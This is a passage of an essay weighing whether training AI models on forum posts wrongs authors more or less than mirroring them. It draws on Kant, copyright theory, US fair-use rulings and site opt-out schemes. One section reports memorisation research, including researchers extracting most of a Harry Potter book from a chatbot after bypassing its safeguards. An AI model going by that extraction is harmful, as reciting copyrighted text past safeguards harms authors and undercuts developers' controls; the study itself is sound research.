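So a writer who flatly rejects the comparison with reading still permits much of the training that the asymmetric stance forbids, and his verdict doesn't depend on whether the hobbyist would refuse. His test also applies to a model as a whole. The same training run can produce a program that helps strangers with their pumps and can be used to flood bookshops with bad novels, and her post has contributed to both. Kaufman noticed a related problem with relying on permission to protect livelihoods. If a company trained a model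 only on licensed and public-domain work, the people it paid would benefit, but a much larger number would still lose their jobs and get nothing. Crowding people out may be a serious wrong, but asking the hobbyist wouldn't prevent it.

### Freedom of thought

The defender still needs to explain why the hobbyist can't forbid plumbers to learn from her post but can forbid companies to train on it. The philosopher James McIntyre offers an explanation in a 2026 paper, *The Right to Restrict AI Training*, which Bozenhard summarises and criticises. If authors have something like a patent on their works, they can block many uses that copyright allows. This right usually gives way to a human reader's right to freedom of thought, which would mean little if authors could forbid people to learn from what they read. A model has no moral status, so it has no freedom of thought. Nothing therefore outweighs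 the author's right when a company trains on the post, and the company has to ask permission.

On this argument, the plumber's freedom to think overrides a note against plumbers, while a note against AI training stands. But McIntyre ends up doubting that authors have so strong a right, because of what authorship is. The pump post shows why someone might doubt it. The hobbyist wrote the sentences, but she didn't discover the facts about shaft seals, which she probably got from a manual or an older relative. An inventor has to show that an invention is new and not obvious to get a patent, whereas the hobbyist got her copyright just by writing the post.

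The blog essay *why training ai cant be ip theft* (2025) describes how a separate "learning right" could allow authors to let everyone view a work but bar them from using it in any process that eventually creates something new. That would restrict apprentices, critics and parodists as well as AI companies. Freedom of thought might protect most of them, but it would be odd if ordinary learning needed an exception to authors' rights.

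McIntyre's argument also depends on whose freedom is at stake, because the people who run models have freedom of thought even if the models do not. *Preserving the Freedom to Learn in AI* (Perault, 2026), written for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, defends a "freedom to learn": anyone who can lawfully access information may read it, analyse it and build on it. This is convincing for some kinds of machine analysis. A linguist who uses a program to count how often forum members write "gasket" is pursuing a thought, and banning the program would hinder her thinking.

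It is less convincing for a chatbot company. Its engineers probably have no interest in pumps, and they learn nothing about pumps when the program adjusts the model's parameters. Freedom of thought therefore seems to protect the linguist but give the company little protection. But the company needs that protection only if authors have the strong right that McIntyre doubts.

If authors did have a right to refuse uses that aren't an exercise of thought, the mirror's operator would need the hobbyist's permission, just as the company would. Saving her page to a server is no more an exercise of thought than training is.

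### The gallery that bans cameras

McIntyre prefers another argument, that owners may decide which copying technologies to allow on their premises. An art gallery may let visitors look at the pictures and still forbid photography. In the same way, the owner of a website may let people browse it and forbid crawlers that collect text for training. Visitors remain as free to look and learn as before, and the argument doesn't give authors a right over every use of their work.

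On some sites this gives the asymmetric stance reasonable support. SourceHut allows bulk collection for archives but forbids it for training, much as a gallery might allow sketching but ban cameras. The right to set such rules belongs to the owner of the site or gallery, though. A visitor who secretly photographs a painting wrongs the gallery, but it is much less clear that he wrongs the painter. The hobbyist who posts on a forum he doesn't own is in the painter's position.

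McIntyre replies that creators sometimes have enough leverage to negotiate protection with the owners. Bozenhard thinks this ignores how power works in the art world. A few famous artists can make demands, but most depend on galleries for buyers, reputation and prices. The big online platforms have at least as much power over the people who post there. Bozenhard's example is Meta, which trains AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts going back to 2007 and in many countries gives users no practical way to refuse. Artists who object can leave, but they lose the audience they joined to reach.

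On the gallery argument, Meta breaks no house rules when it trains on posts that it hosts, and it could also forbid outsiders to mirror those posts. The argument therefore supports allowing training and forbidding republishing just as well as it supports SourceHut's policy, which does the reverse. The example also suits defenders of republishing poorly, because a gallery that bans cameras usually does so to keep people from making and spreading pictures of the paintings, which is much closer to mirroring than to training.

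### Answering for what one takes

Bozenhard instead looks for the difference in the learner. Intentions, desires and motives usually guide a person's learning, and they are conscious of much of what they learn. More importantly for Bozenhard, people can be responsible for how they use other creators' work, which he calls inspirational responsibility. This responsibility is partly moral, as when a plagiarist deserves blame for taking without credit, and partly aesthetic. James Joyce deserves praise for what *Ulysses* does with the *Odyssey*, while some fan fiction writers may deserve criticism for adding nothing interesting to the original.

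Bozenhard extends this responsibility to reading. A man with a book of misogynistic jokes may have to explain why he is reading it. Nobody blames a model for extracting patterns from the same book or asks it to justify itself, though Bozenhard acknowledges that a few philosophers think AI systems can be blameworthy. He thinks people must keep holding one another responsible in this way, because attribution, originality and trust among creators depend on it. *Letter from an unplugged region of my mind* (2026) makes the related point that people choose their friends, music and books, and schoolchildren resist lessons that seem neither pleasant nor useful, but a model has no say in what it learns from.

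But developers choose the sources and the filters, and they can give reasons for their choices or fail to. Bozenhard anticipates this objection and replies that responsibility may then be so widely spread that there is an "abundance" of it, an idea he takes from the philosopher Kiener. This reply is weak, because a complaint can still stand when many people share responsibility. If forty people make a film with a stolen plot, the plot's writer can still take her complaint to the studio. People can likewise take complaints about training to the AI company.

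A narrower difference remains in that a plumber may remember learning on the forum to check the seal before the housing, and perhaps even the hobbyist's username, while a developer usually can't say what the pump post did to the model. This is a real loss in fiction or scholarship, where people care a great deal about who influenced whom. The loss is slight for a repair tip, since plumbers don't usually say where they learned one.

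It is also hard to get from this difference to a duty to ask authors for permission. A model trained only on licensed novels, whose authors were willing and well paid, is no more responsible for what it borrows than a model trained on pirated copies. If learning without responsibility damages creative life, permission doesn't repair the damage. Bozenhard leaves open what property right could follow from his idea.

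If inspirational responsibility is what matters, it separates quotation from other kinds of republishing, and puts mirrors, archives and automatic bridges on the same side as training. Someone who quotes the hobbyist has chosen her sentences, their new setting and whether to credit her, and can answer for those choices. The program that mirrors the forum every night doesn't choose anything. Its operator can answer for mirroring the forum in general, much as a developer can answer for training on it in general.

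### What readers can do for an author

Ed Newton-Rex, a composer who founded a non-profit that certifies AI models made without unlicensed copyrighted work, calls learning from one another part of "the social contract of being a creator" in Publishers Weekly's *Unethical AI training harms creators and society, argues AI pioneer*. In the Copyright Alliance article, he says everyone who wrote a book or a song knew that other people would learn from it, so that was "priced in". But he argues that nobody published expecting AI systems to learn from the work and then produce competing content at scale. Another commenter on Kaufman's post reached the opposite conclusion, reasoning that a blogger wouldn't go after readers who apply what the blog teaches and so has already given permission.

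For a post from 2012, long before ChatGPT, Newton-Rex probably has the stronger argument. But what the poster expected can't explain why people may learn from the post. The hobbyist never agreed to let plumbers learn from hers, and her note shows that she would have refused, yet they may learn from it anyway. So the lack of an agreement about training doesn't by itself make training wrong.

Brauneis makes a more useful point about readers when he lists why people put their work where anyone can see it. They may want to persuade others on a public issue, sell things or concert tickets, earn money from advertisements, be liked and respected, or keep friends and family up to date. All of these aims need an audience that can react to the work, remember the reaction and act on it. Someone who finds the pump post useful may thank the hobbyist, look up her other posts or trust her advice next time,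 but a training program does none of these things.

Unlike the differences in scale and responsibility, this difference separates training from mirrors as well as from reading. People who find the post on a mirror can still like it, remember the username and look for its author. Brauneis similarly observes that when a website displays photographs from other sites, the photographer loses control over the setting but still builds a reputation with viewers.

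This favors the asymmetric stance, but it is a version of step 3 of the likely-wishes argument. A use isn't wrong just because it does nothing for the author, as when someone saves a private copy of her post. Brauneis asks whether copyright law should treat training as reading, and he can answer no without deciding whether training wrongs anyone.

The freedom to read and learn doesn't cover republishing either. The plumber may use the hobbyist's method for the rest of his career, but if he prints her whole post in his brochure, most people would say he should have asked. In one respect, training is closer than mirroring to what he may do without asking, because the model ordinarily ends up with some of what the post taught, while the mirror copies the post itself. A defender who shows that training isn't reading has removed an excuse for training but hasn't provided one for mirroring.

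## The objection that republishing takes more from the author

The mirror's operator takes the whole pump post and shows it to readers under the hobbyist's username, while training on the post changes a model only very slightly. On an old view of what people owe to authors, republishing is therefore the main wrong, and training is a smaller one or no wrong at all. The asymmetric stance reverses this ranking by allowing republishing and forbidding training.

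The blogger giovanh, who opposes a "learning right" for authors, makes the modern version of this objection in terms of copyright. The law reserves a few acts to authors, above all making copies, and leaves people free to do everything else with a published work, including looking at it and learning from it. In giovanh's view, this also matches what people expect. Someone who posts a drawing knows strangers will see it but doesn't expect them to hand out copies or sell it.

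A defender of the stance can answer that the law's list of acts reserved for authors may be morally arbitrary. Anyone making the objection therefore has to explain why republishing in particular wrongs an author, and one of the best explanations dates from about 240 years ago.

### Kant on speaking in another person's name

In 1785 the German philosopher Immanuel Kant, in *Of the Injustice of Counterfeiting Books*, tried to explain what was wrong with reprinting a book without permission, as other publishers did with his own. He didn't think the answer was that the reprinter takes the author's property. An author's thoughts remain his however many people reprint them, and someone who buys a copy owns it and may burn it in front of him. Kant's answer was that a book is a speech, which the author makes to the public through a publisher. The argument runs like this:

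1. Anyone who conducts another person's business in that person's name and against his will must hand over the profits and make good any loss.
2. To publish a book is to conduct the author's business in his name, because the publisher presents him as speaking to the public.
3. An unauthorised publisher does this against the will of the people entitled to decide.
4. So he must hand over his profits and make good the loss.

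The argument depends mostly on its second step. The owner of a copy may do whatever he can do with it in his own name, but that doesn't include publishing it, because the speech isn't his. If your sister writes you a letter, you own the paper, but you aren't entitled to read it out at a meeting as her address to the members. When Kant restated the argument in 1797, he said that a publisher needs a mandate, meaning authority from the author to speak for him. Kawohl, in *Commentary on Kant's essay "On the Injustice of Reprinting Books" (1785)*, calls the reprinter's wrong "agency without authority".

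The mirror fits this description well. It presents the hobbyist as speaking, under her username, to the readers of a site she may never have heard of, and she never authorized its operator to speak for her. Training doesn't fit, because nobody is speaking in her name when the chatbot tells a stranger to check the shaft seal. Kant allowed people to abridge or rework another author's book and publish the result as their own, so long as they didn't put the original author's name on it.

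His theory has some odd results, though. He held that a drawing or a sculpture is a thing and not a speech, so anyone who has a copy may reproduce it and sell the reproductions. Illustrators, who are among the angriest critics of AI, would therefore have no complaint against a mirror of their work. He also thought unauthorised translation was not wrong, so a site could publish every post on the forum in Spanish. According to Kawohl, very few jurists adopted the theory, and in 1907 the jurist Josef Kohler called it the product of "a wholly unjuristic mind".

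It failed partly for a reason that makes it fit forum posts better than novels. Kawohl explains that Kant belonged to a class of professors and officials who had salaries and regarded money as a base motive for writing. The next generation of writers lived by their writing and wanted a property right they could sell. In this respect, a hobbyist who posts on a forum is more like Kant than like a modern novelist.

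Kant's 1785 essay still gives defenders of republishing some support. In it, the wrongdoer acts in the author's name *and against his will*, and the second condition isn't met if the hobbyist is glad to be on the mirror. Kant's 1797 version is stricter, because a publisher without a mandate does wrong whether or not the author would have given him one.

Kant said that nobody may presume an author's consent, but his reason was commercial. He argued that an author has normally given one publisher the exclusive right to the book, and that two editions for the same readers would ruin both publishers. He thought the reprinter injured the authorised publisher, not the author. A forum seldom has an exclusive right to its members' posts, and a second copy of a repair thread is unlikely to ruin anybody. Kant's reason for not presuming consent therefore does not apply here, although the presumption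 may still be wrong, as it evidently was for many Mastodon users.

Kant also offers some support for rescuing closing forums. He says that if an author dies after delivering a manuscript, the publisher may not suppress it, and if the publisher lets the copies run out, the public may have the book published elsewhere. A forum owner who switches off the server is much like a publisher who lets the copies run out. This argument doesn't justify mirroring a forum that is still running.

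The reverse ranking is right that the mirror takes more of what is distinctively the hobbyist's, namely her sentences and her name. But how much a use takes doesn't determine whether she welcomes it. A dinner guest eats far more of your food than a stranger who takes one apple from your tree, but only the stranger needed to ask. To use this reply, the defender has to show that the mirror's operator is something like a guest.

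### Copying that nobody reads

Drassinower (2015), in *What's Wrong with Copying?*, built a theory of modern copyright on a similar idea. He holds that a work is a communicative act, and that an infringer appropriates another person's speech. McDonagh (2016), a law lecturer, explains in the review *Two questions for Professor Drassinower* that the wrong on this theory is "compelled speech", which means making an author speak without her permission, rather than copying as such. Copying for personal use is harmless because it communicates nothing to anyone else.

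McDonagh's examples show how hard it can be to say who is speaking. During the invasion of Iraq, a London production of *Henry V* used the king's rousing battle speech, without rewriting it, to suggest imperial folly. Similarly, the sneering repost of the student's joke has her telling it to a crowd that came to laugh at her. The repost is a better example of compelled speech than a mirrored post about a pump repair.

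Drassinower's theory goes further in excusing copying by machines. Borghi, in *Copyright use and the many faces of property*, describes two cases in which a company copied whole works without permission. One company stored students' essays to check later essays for plagiarism, and Google scanned books to build a search engine. Both won in court because the judges considered their copying fair. Drassinower thinks the companies didn't need that defence, because neither had used the works as works. In Borghi's phrase, a work may be "utilized, but not used". He also mentions *Baker v. Selden*, an American case from 1879, as an example of using a work as instructions for a task, which copyright doesn't restrict. Someone who mends a pump by following the hobbyist's post uses the post in this way.

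The two reviewers are probably writing about different kinds of copying, although they seem to disagree about the theory. McDonagh says that "non-expressive uses" without permission would infringe, but contrasts them with fan fiction and appropriation art, in which the copier adds something of his own. A mirror adds nothing, so on that reading it infringes. Borghi is writing about machine copying that no reader ever sees, and quotes Drassinower directly on the point.

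The American law professor Matthew Sag used the similar term "non-expressive use" in a 2009 article about search engines and other technologies that work by copying. He meant copying a work for a purpose other than letting anyone read or enjoy it. For example, a program that counts how often forum members write "gasket" has to copy every post, but it doesn't show anyone what the posts say. Sag argued that copyright protects authors against others communicating their expression to the public, which this kind of copying doesn't do. He considered this a strong reason to call the copying fair, whereas Drassinower places it outside copyright altogether.

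Training is a harder case than counting words because the loss described earlier rewards the model for predicting the exact word the hobbyist chose, so the model learns from how she wrote as well as from what she knew. For roughly this reason, the US Copyright Office rejected the claim that training is inherently non-expressive in a May 2025 report on AI training. This is a good objection to the word "non-expressive", but a weaker one to the idea behind it. A handwriting expert may study every stroke of a letter without telling anyone what it says. Similarly, training doesn't make the hobbyist speak to anyone as long as nobody gets to read her sentences, however closely the model learns from them.

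Borghi accepts most of this but worries that a free use can leave the user owning something he didn't originate. He compares it with the case of John Moore, a leukaemia patient whose doctors developed a patented cell line from his samples. In 1990 the Supreme Court of California dismissed Moore's claim to own any of it. An AI company may likewise take posts that anyone could read, keep the resulting model secret and charge for access to it, while a mirror's operator gains no control over the forum he copies.

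This real difference between the two uses favors the asymmetric stance. But the stance also condemns training by developers who use the same posts and give the model away, as the developers of Olmo 3 did, and a complaint about owning the model doesn't apply to them.

### American rulings on training

American judges have decided several AI training cases under fair use, which permits some copying without a licence. They mostly ask whether the copy serves a new, "transformative" purpose and whether it damages the market for the original. They don't ask whether the author would have agreed.

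In June 2025, Judge William Alsup held in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training a language model on books was fair use. According to the law firm Smart & Biggar's *AI training copies blessed as fair use by U.S. court*, he called the use "exceedingly transformative" because the model produced output of its own. He did not excuse Anthropic for building a permanent library out of pirated copies, and the company later settled that part of the case for $1.5 billion.

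Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta against thirteen authors. PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026) reports that he found the use highly transformative and that the authors had offered no evidence of harm to their market. But he took seriously the possibility that a flood of AI writing could dilute the market for human books without copying any of them. The law professor Jorge Contreras (2026) says that, in the judge's view, training is usually not fair use, and he attributes Meta's win to "poor lawyering" on the other side.

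The most important ruling since then came on 29 September 2026, in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls it the first American appeal decision on whether AI training can be fair use. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in court opinions. ROSS, a start-up, wanted to build a rival, and its contractors wrote about 25,000 training memos, using headnotes to frame the questions. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) held that copying 2,243 of these headnotes was not fair use.

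ROSS never showed the headnotes to its users, who saw only passages from public court opinions. On Drassinower's account, that looks almost entirely like non-use. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) explains why the court disagreed. Westlaw used the headnotes to help people find relevant law, and ROSS used them to build a product that did the same, so the use was "minimally transformative, at best". ROSS could have written its questions from ten million free opinions, but it used the headnotes because that was easier. The court was also not persuaded by the argument that ROSS had taken less than a thousandth of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes.

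The ruling is a good reason to doubt that training takes nothing from an author when nobody reads the copy. ROSS took the editors' judgement about which passages answered which questions and used it to compete with them. But the decision is controversial. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls it "a disservice to fair use". ROSS's program was also not a chatbot and wrote nothing of its own, and the large chatbot cases have not yet produced an appeal ruling. The case against OpenAI was still before a trial judge in New York in October, when the Copyright Alliance (2026) filed a brief supporting the authors and urging the judge not to rely on *Bartz* or *Kadrey*.

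None of these cases involved someone like the hobbyist, who has nothing to sell. Lost sales are the main harm in most disputes about unauthorised copies, but a free copy of a free post costs her no money, so the reverse ranking is much weaker in practice. Platforms do sell forum posts in bulk, however. Reuters reported in 2024 that Google would pay Reddit about $60 million a year for access to its content. Reddit had about 17 billion posts and comments at the time, so that comes to roughly a third of a cent each per year, and the people who wrote them get none of it.

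The dilution Chhabria worries about may matter more to the post's author than lost sales. If people with leaking pumps ask a chatbot, fewer will come to the forum and find her advice. A mirror also draws some visitors away, but they still read her post and see who wrote it.

### Permission inferred from silence

Kant's publisher got his mandate from a contract, but in *Field v. Google* (2006), a federal court in Nevada accepted much less as permission. At the time, Google stored a copy of most pages its crawler visited and linked to that copy beside each search result. Blake Field, a lawyer who had put 51 of his own writings on a website for anyone to read, sued for $2.55 million because Google had stored them and shown them to others.

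Before he published, Field knew about the stored copies and knew that a short tag in a page's code would tell Google not to offer one. He chose not to use it. The court held that this amounted to an implied licence, which is permission given through conduct. It also considered the copying fair. The stored copy let people read a page when the original was unavailable, and a notice at the top labelled it as a copy and linked to the current page. Google removed the links to the stored copies once it learned that Field objected.

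Showing stored pages is republishing, and the ruling suggests that someone could have a mandate to republish without a written agreement. A mirror that labels itself as a copy, links to the original and removes posts on request resembles what Google did. Field's silence also meets both conditions for tacit consent.

The hobbyist is in a weaker position than Field. She writes on a forum that somebody else runs, so she can't add tags to its pages, and she may not know such tags exist. If anyone gave an implied licence, it was the forum's owner.

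The reasoning in *Field* can also apply to training. In 2006 it supported only republishing, since nobody could foresee chatbots. But a site owner who now knows which crawlers collect text for training, and chooses not to block them when one line would do it, is behaving much as Field did. Someone who relies on *Field* to defend a new mirror will therefore find it hard to reject the same defense from an AI company.

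### When a model repeats the post

The argument that training wrongs an author less than republishing does assumes that the model won't reproduce the author's words for others to read. If it reproduces a post for a stranger, it is republishing that post. Cleary Gottlieb's *The Open Questions in US Generative AI Copyright Litigation*, a law firm's survey, notes that the 2025 rulings for Anthropic and Meta were about models that don't substantially reproduce their training text.

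A. Feder Cooper and colleagues (2025) measured how much of particular books some open models had memorised. They gave the model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as memorised if that probability was at least one half. This is a very demanding test, because the model has to get all 50 tokens right. If *p* is the typical probability it gives to each correct token, then

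*p*⁵⁰ ≥ 0.5, so *p* ≥ 0.986

To pass the test, the model must give each correct token a probability of about 98.6%. At one in thirteen, the typical probability in the small OPEN-1B run, the chance of producing 50 exact tokens would be about one in 10⁵⁶. A model that passes has therefore stored the passage in some form, rather than just writing in a similar way.

Meta's Llama 3.1 70B passed the test for 42% of the first Harry Potter book, but for only about 0.13% of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, the first-named plaintiff in the case against Meta. In a January 2026 follow-up on commercial chatbots, Ahmed Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues extracted almost 96% of the same Harry Potter book nearly word for word from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet after bypassing its safeguards. They extracted about 77% from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro without bypassing any. Those models are no longer current,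 and companies can block recitation more strictly, but text that a filter blocks may still be in the model.

The hobbyist's post is much more like *Sandman Slim* than Harry Potter. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found in 2022 that a model is more likely to repeat a passage if the training data contains more copies of it. Thousands of people have quoted Harry Potter, but the pump post may exist in only two places, and a developer who removes duplicates will keep only one. A chatbot is therefore very unlikely ever to recite her post, while the mirror shows it to everyone who opens the page.

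Copies also contribute to the problem. If hundreds of sites repost a comment and the developer's filter misses some of the copies, a model becomes more likely to memorize it. People who repost freely therefore make it a little more likely that training will lead to republishing.

When a chatbot does recite a post, the result is usually worse than the mirror, because the stranger reads the hobbyist's sentences with no username, as though the program had composed them. Kant thought it a contradiction to deliver in one's own name a speech one knows is another person's. The law review note *Training AI on User-Generated Content* reports OpenAI's view that recitation is a rare bug the company will soon eliminate. If it succeeds, this will no longer be a reason to treat training as harshly as republishing.

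### Can someone who reposts freely call training theft?

Many critics of AI companies say that training is theft. The law review note cites influencers with millions of followers who say this, as well as the drawing app Procreate, which advertises that generative AI is "built on a foundation of theft". The objection that republishing takes more from the author is awkward for any of these critics who also think people may repost what they like, because a reposter takes the whole post, while an AI company ordinarily keeps no readable copy.

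Neither republishing nor training takes anything away from the author, who still has her post. Critics who call training theft usually mean something looser, and most of the looser meanings also cover republishing. The law review note draws on John Locke's view that people own what they make by their labour. It argues that a company that trains on posts takes the products of labour, however slight, without paying. A mirror site that sells advertisements does the same, and it takes the finished product. The note also argues that a post may express its author's personality, so training on it without her consent crosses a personal boundary. But a repost displays that personality in full, while training mixes it with the work of millions of other people.

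Theft can also mean taking the credit. That definition separates most reposts from most training, because reposts normally carry the author's name. It would also condemn people who repost without the name, which seems fair. However, the chatbot's ordinary answer about shaft seals contains none of the hobbyist's sentences, and a plumber who passes on her tip without naming her is hardly a thief.

Whether the critic is consistent depends on why he thinks reposting is allowed. Some people think copying can't be theft because the original is still there. As the commenter on LWN complained, they can't then call training theft, though they may object to it on other grounds.

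Other people think reposting is allowed because authors permit it. They can call AI training stealing without contradicting themselves. A farmer may let anyone walk across his field but forbid digging gravel from it, and a person who digs there anyway is stealing even though the walkers aren't. On this view, the hobbyist controls her post and has permitted reposting but not training.

That position is consistent, but it has the same drawback as Enoch's idea of sovereignty, because a guess about authors' wishes can no longer justify the mirror. If posts belong to their authors as firmly as the gravel belongs to the farmer, copying them without actual permission is also theft.

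Stronger copyright also carries a practical risk. Craig (2025), in *The AI-Copyright Trap*, warns against assuming that copyright is the best tool for protecting creators from AI, and thinks it is likely to do more harm than good. This warning matters especially to people who repost freely. Copyright already covers making and showing copies, so if authors gained stronger control over their posts, they could enforce it more easily against a mirror than against an AI company. Anyone can see the post on a mirror, while the hobbyist would struggle to prove that a company had trained on hers.

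## Permitting one use while forbidding the other in practice

People who like mirrors and dislike training need a rule that names training, and some websites already have one.

### Rules that websites have written

SourceHut's is the clearest. Under SourceHut's terms, anyone may use crawlers to collect its public data in bulk for search indexing, open-access research or archiving. Nobody may use them to collect data for solicitation, profit or training a machine learning model. A crawler must also identify its operator, go slowly enough not to disturb other users, and obey robots.txt, the file in which a site's owner lists what crawlers may fetch. (The ban on profit is a little odd beside the permission for search indexing, since the big search companies don't index the web as a charity.)

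SourceHut had an early version of this rule in 2018, four years before ChatGPT. It allowed people to collect data for archives and open-access research but not for profit. *You cannot have our user's data* (DeVault, 2025), by SourceHut's founder, explains why he now wanted the rule to mention AI training explicitly. Reckless crawlers were causing outages and raising costs for people who maintain websites, but he was more concerned that AI companies assumed they were entitled to the data. He thought nobody was entitled to it, and that its "intended audience" was people who use or contribute to open source software. SourceHut would refuse to share the data in bulk even for money, because it "is not ours to sell".

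The complaint about outages concerns how companies collect data, and a training crawler that fetched each page once, slowly, would resolve it. The argument about intended audience is closer to the likely-wishes argument, but it doesn't separate the two uses either, because a historian who reads abandoned code in an archive in 2060 won't be a contributor to open source software. DeVault judges a bulk use by whether it directly serves SourceHut's mission of improving open source software. An archive arguably does, but then a model that finds bugs in open source programs arguably does too.

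In August 2026, SourceHut acknowledged that language models find real security bugs and help some programmers, but concluded that the harms were greater, above all to the climate. Its staff also accused AI companies of taking software "by force" and ignoring the wishes of the people who wrote it. They left the rules for crawlers unchanged, but announced that from 10 September users may not host original content that they wrote with language models or that helps people use them. The staff limited the ban to "original" content so that people could still host mirrors of projects such as the Linux kernel, which accepts AI-assisted code.

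The staff made this decision themselves after finding broad support in a discussion. Their ban on training also applies to every user, so an author like Gwern, who uploads carefully documented code for future models to learn from, would have to put it somewhere else.

In July 2026, the members who govern Codeberg, a non-profit code host, voted to promise that it will not use people's code or data to train generative AI. They also voted, by 358 to 144 with 14 abstentions, to prohibit "vibe-coded" projects, which people build largely by instructing an AI. Codeberg says about half of active members voted, so roughly a third of active members supported the ban. It gives no vote count for the training promise but describes the ban as more controversial.

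The promise binds only Codeberg. Anybody can download a project there with a single command, yet AI companies' crawlers try to read every page, including each filtered view of a list and old versions of files that never changed. Codeberg also complains of "license laundering". Some programmers publish under copyleft licences, which let anyone copy and alter the code if they share the result on the same terms. A mirror of the code keeps its licence, whereas a model trained on the code may produce something similar without one. Copyleft authors therefore have good reason to treat the two uses differently, but the hobbyist attached no such condition to her pump post.

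The Organization for Transformative Works, the non-profit that runs the fan fiction site Archive of Our Own, accepts responsible collection by academics, fans who save stories to the Wayback Machine, and Google's search index, according to its undated statement *AI and Data Scraping on the Archive*. In December 2022, however, the site asked Common Crawl not to collect its pages, because developers train AI models on Common Crawl's data. The organisation's lawyers have told the US Copyright Office that authors should be able to opt out of training.

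Common Crawl and the Wayback Machine are both archives of the web, but readers open the Wayback Machine one page at a time, while developers download Common Crawl in bulk. It is sensible to treat the two differently for this reason, but doing so distinguishes archives by their likely users and does not separate republishing from training.

This distinction is also hard to enforce. The Organization for Transformative Works explains that AI companies often collect pages with the same techniques as everyone else, so a site that tried to block all scraping would also block uses it wants to keep. The organization instead slows down mass downloads, with no exception for researchers. It also suggests that worried authors show their stories only to registered users, which shuts out readers without an account. One commenter objected to the opt-out because some writers don't know that anyone is training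 on their work, and others have died.

### Letting each author choose

A site-wide rule gives every author the same answer. In March 2025 Bluesky proposed letting each user give their own, in a feature called user intents. Users could state a preference about four kinds of reuse: generative AI, bridging to other networks, bulk datasets, and public archiving. Each preference could be allow, disallow or undefined, and would apply across every app built on Bluesky's technical standard. A user who wanted archives to keep her posts but didn't want AI companies to have them could publish this record, shown here without its timestamps:

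```
{
  "$type": "org.user-intents.declaration",
  "publicAccessArchive":        { "allow": true },
  "protocolBridging":           { "allow": true },
  "bulkDataset":                { "allow": false },
  "syntheticContentGeneration": { "allow": false }
}
```

If she left a line out, her preference about that use would be undefined. The line for bulk datasets is useful because it covers collections like the one of a million Bluesky posts, which angered many people in 2024. That collection counted as republishing, but very few people download a million posts to read them. A separate line lets her refuse such collections without deciding which of the two uses they resemble more.

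A program can apply this sort of record without confusing the two permissions. Aaron Steven White, writing in April 2026, sketches how. Each action in his scheme may cover smaller ones:

covers(train, ingest) = true
covers(train, fine-tune) = true
covers(train, archive) = false, because nobody listed it

A ban on training also covers taking the data in, so a crawler collecting data for training should stop. The ban doesn't cover archiving, so a crawler collecting data for an archive checks for a separate permission and finds one. The scheme works because it treats the list of rules as complete. If a missing entry meant "unknown" instead, the archive might have to ask the user. White also points out that Bluesky's four switches are rather blunt. A user can't, for example, let academics fine-tune a model on her photos (train a finished model further on a narrower set of examples) while keeping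 the photos out of its initial training.

Some Bluesky users took the proposal as a surrender to AI companies. BusinessGhana's *Bluesky users debate plans around user data and AI training* quotes one who replied "Oh, hell no!" The writer Molly White found the anger strange, because companies were already scraping posts and the proposal would at least let people object. She thought its weakness was that it relied on scrapers to respect it voluntarily, when some AI companies had ignored robots.txt or pirated material.

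An undefined preference is a bigger problem for the asymmetric stance, because under the proposal whoever wants the data decides what a blank means. Fediverse Report expects that most people will never change the default and that organisations wanting the posts will interpret a blank in their own favour. If Bluesky's users responded as rarely as Mastodon's did to its search setting, about 96 in 100 would leave everything blank.

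The asymmetric stance is about people who have stated no preference, because it concerns uses that nobody asked them about. In this system, it means treating a blank setting as a yes for an archive and a no for a trainer. Bluesky declined to set any such rule. That kept the company from deciding for everyone, including people who use other apps on the same network, but it did not resolve the hard question of how to interpret a blank. Fediverse Report suggests that Mastodon-style networks could do better by letting each server choose its own defaults. A photo server for close friends could restrict reuse by default, and one for professional bloggers could allow it. Newcomers would then have some idea of what they were joining, so their silence would mean slightly more.

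A year later, in April 2026, Barrett, who built Bridgy Fed, wrote that the proposal had "stalled" inside Bluesky's company. He was commenting on *Add community.lexicon.preference.ai lexicon* (ngerakines, 2026), a volunteer effort to replace the AI part of the proposal. The volunteers adopted the replacement on 25 April. It has separate settings for training, use while a model is answering a question, imitation of a user's style or content, and conversion of posts into numbers for searching by meaning. Users can also refuse training in general and make an exception for one company. But ngerakines left archiving and bridging to Bluesky's own proposal, so users can refuse training with the volunteers' record but can't use it to permit an archive.

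### Standards for the whole web

The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has a working group on AI preferences. Its draft vocabulary, by Keller and Thomson (2026), in *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, has three categories: AI training, AI use and search. A site that refuses training and welcomes search engines would publish a line such as

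train-ai=n, search=y

The definitions are narrower than the labels suggest. Training counts only if it adjusts the parameters of a *generative* model, so a spam filter that learned from the pump post would not count. AI use covers a chatbot that fetches the post while answering someone. Permission for search includes permission to train models that rank results, provided that people see only links and short excerpts. The engineers evidently think that people who refuse training are refusing a particular product, and that these people don't much mind a program learning from their words to send them readers.

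The draft has no category for archiving or for republishing generally. An author can use it to refuse training, but not to allow or refuse archiving, and it doesn't specify what an unknown preference should mean. It also doesn't require anyone to follow a preference. Keller and Thomson caution that the working group hasn't reached consensus on any of the text.

Creative Commons licences have the opposite gap. The non-profit Creative Commons publishes licences that authors attach to their work so that others can copy it, usually on condition of credit. An author can use one to permit mirrors and archives in advance, but not to refuse training. Creative Commons' *Update on CC Signals* (2026) explains that the licences' conditions often don't apply to training, and that people often take a licence as permission to train. An author who adds a line forbidding training can no longer call the work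 Creative Commons-licensed.

| Scheme | Can it refuse training? | Can it permit archiving? | What happens if the author does nothing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SourceHut's terms | Yes, for all users at once | Yes, for all users at once | SourceHut's choice applies |
| Bluesky's proposal | Yes, with generative AI in general | Yes | Whoever wants the data decides |
| The volunteers' record | Yes | No | Whoever wants the data decides |
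| Internet standards draft | Yes | No | The draft leaves it open |
| Creative Commons licences | No | Yes | Ordinary copyright applies |

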